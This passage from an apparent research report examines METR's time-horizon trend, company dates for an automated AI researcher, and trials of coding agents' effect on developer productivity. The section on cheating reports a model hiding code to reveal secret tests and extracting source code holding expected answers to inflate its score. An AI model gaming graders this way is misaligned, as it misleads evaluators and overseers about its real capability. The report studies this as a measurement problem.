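METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure on 3 March 2026. The procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizon for strong models. According to a March analysis by METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January value for Claude Opus 4.5 is somewhat too high.

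The same analysis tried many other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, and most of them lowered its 12-hour horizon:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public gave 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success gave 9 hours. The model's real results were worse than that, but its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and so stretched it towards longer tasks.
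- Correcting for errors in the task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes, with a lot of uncertainty. METR reckons that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four.

### Choosing a doubling time

To turn the series into a forecast, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. In the January 2026 release, the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 for models since 2023 and 89 for models since 2024.

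The choice of tasks also affects these numbers. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The new set lowered the horizons of two early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Later sources mostly put the doubling time at about four months. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg takes doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023 from a later METR results file that covers 26 models. The March correction therefore changed the level of recent horizons more than the trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also gives four months. It attributes that figure to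 the original plot, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on agents' work may explain the faster growth since 2024. If so, growth could stay fast while companies expand this training, or slow once they have made the easy gains. The 2025 paper also had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, the shortest window, and expressed low confidence in their trend.

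Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a different reason for caution. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models of 2023 and 2024 were moving through this easier range, so trends fitted to data starting in those years may overstate the pace to expect later.

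The easy stretch can't explain all of the speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a 60-minute horizon in February 2025. Over the nine months from then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon doubled 2.4 times, or once every 113 days. That doubling time is calculated from two noisy points, but it is much closer to four months than to seven.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues projected the trend forward to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long, so a system with this horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They put the date at around 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

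Repeating this calculation with the January 2026 table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A horizon of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, is about 31 times as long, which is 4.97 doublings.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Time needed | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 |
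| Since 2019 | 196 days | 974 days | July 2028 |

Changing only the window moves the date by about 17 months. These dates are this report's calculations, not a METR forecast, and they use the horizon from before the March correction. Starting from a horizon 20% lower would delay them by one to two months. The uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon has a larger effect. With a doubling time of 131 days, the projected date is January 2028 from the bottom of its confidence interval and April 2027 from the top.

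Even the date in the slowest row is about a year earlier than the central estimate in the 2025 paper, although the doubling times are almost the same. The paper extended a line through all the models since 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5 lies above that line.

September 2027 seems the most reasonable of the three dates, because the 131-day trend is based on more models than the 89-day one and leaves out the slower years before GPT-4. The date assumes that growth stays exponential. Kwa and colleagues think a shortage of computing power could slow growth, while AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. They also point out that a system able to do any task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Reaching that point would require growth to become faster than exponential. Forecasters disagree about when this would happen, and METR notes that this assumption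 alone can move the AI Futures model's date for automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls between the second and third dates. The horizon would reach 167 hours that month if it doubled about every 170 days. But the target is a system that carries out research projects, and a system with a month-long horizon on METR's tasks might not be able to do that.

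### From a time horizon to automated research

A system with a horizon of 167 hours would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long, about a month of work. It would probably finish them much faster, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the system works alone. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in each group could safely delegate a lot of work, but a manager with a new research problem usually doesn't know which group it belongs to.

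Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a chart with a 50% success threshold does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap was about tenfold, with an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. If that ratio held, models would reach a month-long horizon at 80% about 15 months after reaching one at 50% (3.4 doublings of 131 days each). METR says some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more, but it cannot measure horizons at such rates, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length.

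Kwa and colleagues have a partial answer to Marcus. In their data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, so requiring higher reliability would delay the projected dates without stopping the trend. Nobody has shown that this holds at 98% reliability.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human completion times come from a small and biased sample of people. Those times depend heavily on who does the work. In one METR experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The success of AI agents matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take a capable newcomer. At the same ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 167 hours would take someone who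 knew the project 9 to 33 hours, though background knowledge probably saves proportionally less time on longer tasks.

An error that changes all task lengths by the same factor has a limited effect on a forecast. If every task were ten times shorter than METR estimates, the date of a 167-hour horizon would move by 3.3 doublings, or 14 months with a doubling time of 131 days. An error that grows with task length is worse, because it would change the slope of the trend. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent mistake in the other estimates could distort the measured speedup in progress in 2025.

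The tasks are also much tidier than research. A program can score all of them, none require working with other people or agents, few can be ruined by a single mistake, and the instructions contain nearly all the necessary information. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or limited resources. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks that take people the same amount of time, each additional point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. If that relationship held up to a score of 9, a model with a 50% chance of completing a task of average messiness would almost never succeed on a paper that takes a person just as long.

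METR's main reply to such objections is that the trend has held wherever it has looked. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the tidier half of tasks under an hour. On SWE-bench Verified the horizon doubled even faster, about every 70 days, although METR suspects that the human time estimates for the easiest tasks are too low, which would exaggerate the growth. A later METR study found similar exponential trends in other fields. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

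This reply supports the claim that AI systems are improving quickly at many kinds of work. It is weaker support for a specific date, because a field with a horizon 40 times shorter lags by more than five doublings, or about two years if the doubling time is 131 days. None of METR's tasks were nearly as messy as writing a research paper, so the trend in the messier half is weak evidence about research itself. Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's chart implies and are growing more slowly.

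### Cheating, and tests closer to research

By mid-2026 the tidiness of the tasks was causing trouble for the measurement itself. A program that scores results automatically can be fooled, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, tried to do so more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how one counts these attempts, as METR (2026) reported in June:

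| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest results are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The highest is also well past a month of work, so anyone who accepted it could claim that the 167-hour milestone had already passed. METR considered none of the three results robust, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

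METR has since tried measures that don't depend on human task times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one from July 2026, the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human below that budget and worse value above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

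METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed, though it stressed that this figure is very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be used but found many of them unoriginal. The agents gained little from a larger budget, as they had on RE-Bench, even though the task is real AI research with an exact score, which should suit AI systems well. It is only one task, however, and so many rounds of optimisation have made it unusually hard to improve on.

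On 20 November 2026, METR released its first major update to the time-horizon chart since the spring. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America, they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Because designing evaluations is ordinary work in alignment research, that failure is better evidence about the alignment bet than another doubling on coding tasks would be.

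## October 2025: developers set dates for an automated researcher

By autumn 2025, OpenAI was planning its research on the assumption that AI systems would handle longer and longer tasks. In a livestream by OpenAI (2025) on 28 October, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki made two internal goals public: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

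### What Altman and Pachocki said

Pachocki described the interns as systems that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power. The 2028 system would be "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Altman called the first target an "intern-level AI research assistant" and the second a "legitimate AI researcher" or, when he took questions, "a true automated AI researcher". He thought it more useful to announce and define this goal than to try to satisfy everyone with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. But neither he nor Pachocki defined the automated researcher in much more detail.

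Both men warned that the dates could be wrong. Altman called them plausible and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." The next day in The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo called the dates a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected, though Altman and Pachocki had presented them as goals. A company can set a goal earlier than the date it considers most likely.

Pachocki also asked how such systems could help with alignment research. In the same talk he said that value alignment, which concerns what an AI system fundamentally cares about, is "definitely not solved yet". He was hopeful about leaving a model's written reasoning alone during training so that researchers can read it for signs of what the model is really doing, though he conceded that this method is somewhat fragile. OpenAI had given itself four years to solve alignment in 2023, but it set no date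 for alignment when it set dates for the AI researcher in October 2025.

### The argument from longer tasks

Pachocki measured progress by how long people take to do the tasks that models can do, the same idea as METR's time horizon. He put the models of the time at about five hours and expected that figure to grow rapidly. As evidence, he cited models matching the best people in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants program for five hours a day. His figure was reasonable, since it lies within METR's later confidence interval for GPT-5. But contest problems come with complete instructions and an automatic grader, which makes them even tidier than METR's tasks.

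Neither man showed a calculation linking the five-hour figure to the two dates. The table below extrapolates Pachocki's figure using the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of September 2026 | Horizon at the end of March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 69 hours (9 working days) | 4,900 hours (about two and a half years) |
| 131 days | 30 hours (4 working days) | 540 hours (about three months) |
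| 196 days | 16 hours (2 working days) | 114 hours (about three weeks) |

An intern that handles tasks of a few days is consistent with all three rows. The argument supports the 2028 date much less well, because the projected horizon by then ranges from three weeks to two and a half years. Some research projects take three weeks, but few people would call a system limited to those a fully automated researcher.

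Pachocki did not cite coding agents in his October argument, but by April 2026 they were his first piece of evidence. In a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he said that OpenAI now used Codex for most of its coding, and he took the "explosive growth of coding tools" as a sign that "something here is on track". He also cited progress in research mathematics and physics.

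The Decoder reports that he had typed all his code himself a year earlier, without even autocomplete, but that AI now completed in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding. "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore," he said in the same interview, according to Hvylya, because staff manage groups of Codex agents instead. But he would not let the AI "take the reins and design the whole thing". His experience is good evidence that agents had taken over much of the Build phase, and suggests that Design was still largely his job six months before the intern was due.

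Doug Downey, a scientist at the Allen Institute for AI with no connection to OpenAI, thought that coding agents had inspired much of the excitement about automated research, but he left open whether success at coding carries over to research in general. Heaven (2026) reported his views in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a March article for MIT Technology Review.

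Pachocki answered it in the April podcast with an argument about long tasks. If someone has a year to prove a theorem, it will be clear at the end whether the proof works, but deciding what to do on the first day is an open-ended problem. Very long tasks therefore share a difficulty with tasks that are hard to grade, because both require the system to judge partial progress. If models learn to do this on long mathematical problems, he expects them to improve at less measurable work as well.

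This is a good reason to expect some carry-over, but a finished research project, unlike a finished proof, often doesn't show clearly which first steps helped. In METR's November 2026 results, models were still weaker at judgement than at coding, which suggests that the carry-over had been limited until then.

### More computing power for each problem

The second part of the October argument concerned test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by making many attempts and comparing them. Pachocki thought test-time compute could grow by "orders and orders of magnitude". He argued that people should be willing to use entire data centres for a scientific breakthrough.

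On this view, the first automated researcher could be extremely expensive to run. Altman wrote on X the same day that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips used by most AI systems. He did not say whether this meant a single system working on one problem or thousands of copies working on different ones. This matters for alignment research because thousands of copies could test many ideas at once, while a single system would have to take the problems one at a time.

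More computing power helps only if the system keeps making progress as it uses more. Systems had done so in mathematics and programming contests, but agents gained little from larger budgets on RE-Bench and in METR's test on the model-training contest. These results show that a company cannot count on more chips to produce a better automated researcher. They came from particular models and scaffolds, so they don't show that the approach will fail.

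Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data centres (the industry measures their size by the electricity they use), at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. That is roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. He hoped eventually to add one gigawatt a week at $20 billion each, which would cost about $1 trillion a year, but said OpenAI could not yet afford to start. These data centres would have to serve ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's other products as well as research.

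Developers have to make such plans early. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the computing power Google had in autumn 2026 came from decisions he made in 2024. If OpenAI faces a similar delay, the chips available to an automated researcher in March 2028 will depend largely on decisions from around early 2026.

### What OpenAI meant by an intern

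The description of the intern became more specific between October and April:

| | October 2025, livestream | March 2026, MIT Technology Review | April 2026, podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| How autonomous? | An assistant that speeds up researchers | A system "that you can delegate tasks [to]" | Works mostly alone, but for less time than a full researcher and on more specific tasks |
| How long? | Not stated | Tasks that would take a person "a few days" | No figure for the intern |
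| On whose problems? | Those of OpenAI's researchers | A small number of specific problems, with people setting the goals | A person's "specific technical ideas", such as a way to improve a model or change an evaluation |

Under the October description, a very good coding assistant could have qualified as an intern, since it would also speed up researchers. By March the intern had to complete whole tasks, which made the target harder to meet. But Pachocki also limited the target in April, when he said he did not expect to have systems that year that someone could simply tell to "go solve alignment".

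In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an edited transcript of the April podcast, Pachocki also says that models may soon work on their own for a couple of days. That is how long the model would run, whereas the "few days" in March is how long a person would need.

OpenAI did not announce a test for the intern during the livestream. The podcast's host later asked Pachocki how he would know that the company had reached the target, and whether he would look at a particular workflow. Pachocki explained how an intern differs from a full researcher but did not name a test. The host then suggested as an example a setup published by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, in which AI models improved his own, much simpler models. Pachocki agreed that this was in the spirit of what he had in mind.

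A target that outsiders could check would have needed at least a list of tasks, a required success rate and someone to judge the results. The success rate alone matters a lot. At the ratio Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons, a system that succeeds half the time on 30-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of five to seven and a half hours. The same system could therefore handle "a few days" of work or less than one day, depending on the required success rate, which OpenAI had not given. That left OpenAI to decide whether it had met the target, and in September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had.

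Pachocki said in April that OpenAI had long used mathematical problems to guide its research because they can be very hard but their solutions are easy to check. Now that models were making progress on research-level mathematics, the company cared more about how useful they were in practice, especially for research. That priority makes sense for building a research intern, but usefulness is much harder for an outsider to verify than a proof.

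It is unclear who would choose the research questions under the 2028 target. Pachocki told Heaven that people should still be "in charge and setting the goals", and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the automated researcher would work under human supervision. Fortune (2026), however, described it that month as a system that could set its own research questions. If people assign the projects, they still carry out the Decide phase, which can still limit the pace of research. If the system chooses its own questions, people lose an important chance to direct it towards alignment.

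### Anthropic's earlier dates and Google's caution

Anthropic had published an earlier date for a more ambitious target. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, it said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can use a computer as a person does, and can work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. Such systems could presumably also do AI research, so Anthropic's date implied an automated researcher at least a year before OpenAI's. Anthropic didn't announce a test either, and it would be difficult to design one for matching Nobel Prize winners.

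That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how to design it, at least for a while. His forecast is the easiest of these to check because a company can count lines of code. But he did not make clear whose code he meant, and the share at an AI company can be very different from the share across the software industry.

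Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not set a public date for an automated researcher. In March 2025, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, estimated that human-level AI was five to ten years away. The company was already using AlphaEvolve to improve parts of its own model training, which was evidence that AI could contribute to AI research.

By October 2026 Google's leaders were openly discussing recursive self-improvement (RSI). Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a company video that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He said researchers and the current model "work hand in hand" to make the next one. Later that month Sundar Pichai told Big Technology, "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI." He described agents that help researchers with parts of model development, and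 expected this collaboration to advance into 2027.

The two accounts are compatible. Both men described people and AI systems building models together, which Brin treated as the beginning of self-improvement and Pichai as a long way from its end point. Neither claimed that AI systems were designing their successors with little or no human work. Google DeepMind's assessment of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, also gives little support to such a reading of Brin's remark. The company found no significant overall speed-up of its AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

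Some researchers expected much faster change. According to Hindustan Times, most of the researchers interviewed for an October 2026 Gladstone AI report, including some from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected RSI to emerge within three to twelve months. They may have meant the kind of collaboration Brin described, which had arguably begun already, or the end state, in which case they disagreed sharply with Pichai.

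### Early doubts and incentives

Eleven days before the livestream, Karpathy had been much more cautious than OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he predicted a "decade of agents" and put AGI about ten years away, citing the cognitive weaknesses of current models and the limits of reinforcement learning. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's target, because AGI would have to do much more than AI research. But if an automated researcher arrived in March 2028 and AGI still took another seven years, the researcher would probably have sped up progress only modestly.

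The headline of Palazzolo's article was a question about how realistic the 2028 date was. She linked the goal to OpenAI's commercial focus on coding, since models that write good code could run experiments for the company's researchers. Better coding agents would therefore benefit OpenAI even if it missed the date.

OpenAI had financial reasons to announce ambitious dates. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, pointed out that the company completed its change to a public benefit corporation on the same day, which made it easier to raise capital. Altman said in the livestream that OpenAI would eventually need revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to support its spending, and that it would most likely sell shares to the public. He also argued that OpenAI would need far more data centres if Pachocki's work succeeded, which gave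 investors who believed in an automated researcher by 2028 a reason to fund them.

Google has a similar incentive. According to a commentator in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, the company told investors in October 2026 to expect rapid improvement because of RSI. In *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to free computing power for frontier AI development. That decision is easier to defend if AI research will soon speed itself up. Pichai's caution is more informative because he had something to gain from a bolder claim.

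None of this shows that OpenAI's dates were insincere. Altman said OpenAI published them because the public should know about plans with such large potential effects. Heaven reported that the automated researcher would be OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years, and Pachocki said that the company organised its work around the dates. The dates are good evidence of OpenAI's goals, but less reliable as a forecast of when it would achieve them.

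| Who | When said | Target | Date | Test announced with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", at Nobel level in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Share of code, but whose code is unclear |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | The same |
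| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Human-level AI | 2030 to 2035 | None |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | Intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | None |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | True automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None |
| Sergey Brin, Google | October 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Starting now | None |
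| Sundar Pichai, Google | October 2026 | The end state of recursive self-improvement | "Pretty far" away | None |

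## 2025 and 2026: trials of whether coding agents speed up work

OpenAI expected AI to speed up its researchers well before it could replace them, and its main evidence of a speedup was the spread of coding agents. Benchmarks can't confirm the speedup because they measure what an agent does without a person. Testing whether people get more done with AI requires comparing their work with and without it.

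### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

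The developers completed 246 tasks that took about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The developers and outside experts had expected the opposite. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), so their mistake was specifically about how AI would affect their speed.

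Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions. This fits METR's finding that agents' success depends on how long a task takes a newcomer, since people who already know the code have much less time to save.

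The main strength of the trial is that the developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so writing longer code or splitting work into smaller tasks could not make AI look more productive, as it can in studies that count output. Earlier experiments with a fixed task found that AI cut completion times by 21% and 56%, but those tasks were artificial, such as writing a very basic web server.

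Sixteen people working on code they knew extremely well can't represent all programmers, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. They think AI might provide large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools also improved quickly after the trial ended.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to measure the effect of newer tools. By February 2026 it had data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers both numbers unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

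Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

A hypothetical example shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it reduces the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, it includes only seven tasks. AI reduces their total from 7 hours to 6.5, so the measured saving is 7%.

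METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to give up AI. Some developers now worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was no longer clear how much time to count for each task.

METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the data as suggesting "material acceleration" from newer models, but METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of that acceleration. TFD's outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Even 12% is small, but the analysis can't include tasks that developers never submitted.

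The refusals are some evidence that AI had become more useful, but they are not good evidence that it sped up work, since people may also prefer AI for making work less tiring. Some developers in the first trial said that using AI took less effort, even though it slowed participants down on average.

### More code than people could review

Studies of company records avoid this problem because they don't ask anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes, usually for a colleague to review before it becomes part of the product.

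The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Not all of that increase came from AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If one developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase (1.5 / 1.2). Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time. The direction of the effect is therefore much better supported than its size.

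The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in projects from before 2022, where the effect was not statistically significant. METR's first trial also took place in old, large projects, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

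Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the increase in pull requests. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

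The company therefore got some of its extra output by having people check less of it. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects. The measure would be even less reassuring in research, where a bug in an experiment can go unnoticed because the wrong result it produces looks plausible.

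AI developers may be having similar problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests, which suggests that they were reading code less closely.

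### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because many were probably using AI privately.

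The table shows how much each measure had risen 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using each kind of tool. The last column combines all three kinds.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents given a task to do alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
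| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The study found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by up to 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They also found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the large app marketplaces they studied, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of them.

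Some of the estimated gain may come from timing, because people tend to pick up new tools when they are about to do a lot of work. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two tools that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other, Docker, was followed by 23% more commits. Even if that whole 23% came from timing, most of the 109% rise for agents would remain. The gain also varied widely between developers. Agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active quarter, who are probably more like the staff of an AI company.

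A count of releases could understate progress because a release can contain one improvement or fifty, but it is closer to what users receive than a count of lines of code. Each step before a release produces work that people must check, combine or finish, so a large increase there may only lengthen the queue at the next step. Lines of code are the worst measure because AI can also write more of them to do the same job.

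The two studies offer different evidence on why the gains grow over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose as developers used AI more, but the study could not separate this from the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits was stable for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models are the main cause. If so, further gains depend mostly on new model releases, but if practice matters more, the gains should level off once most developers are experienced.

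### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, of which coding is a share p. AI makes coding s times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged. Coding now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the law:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

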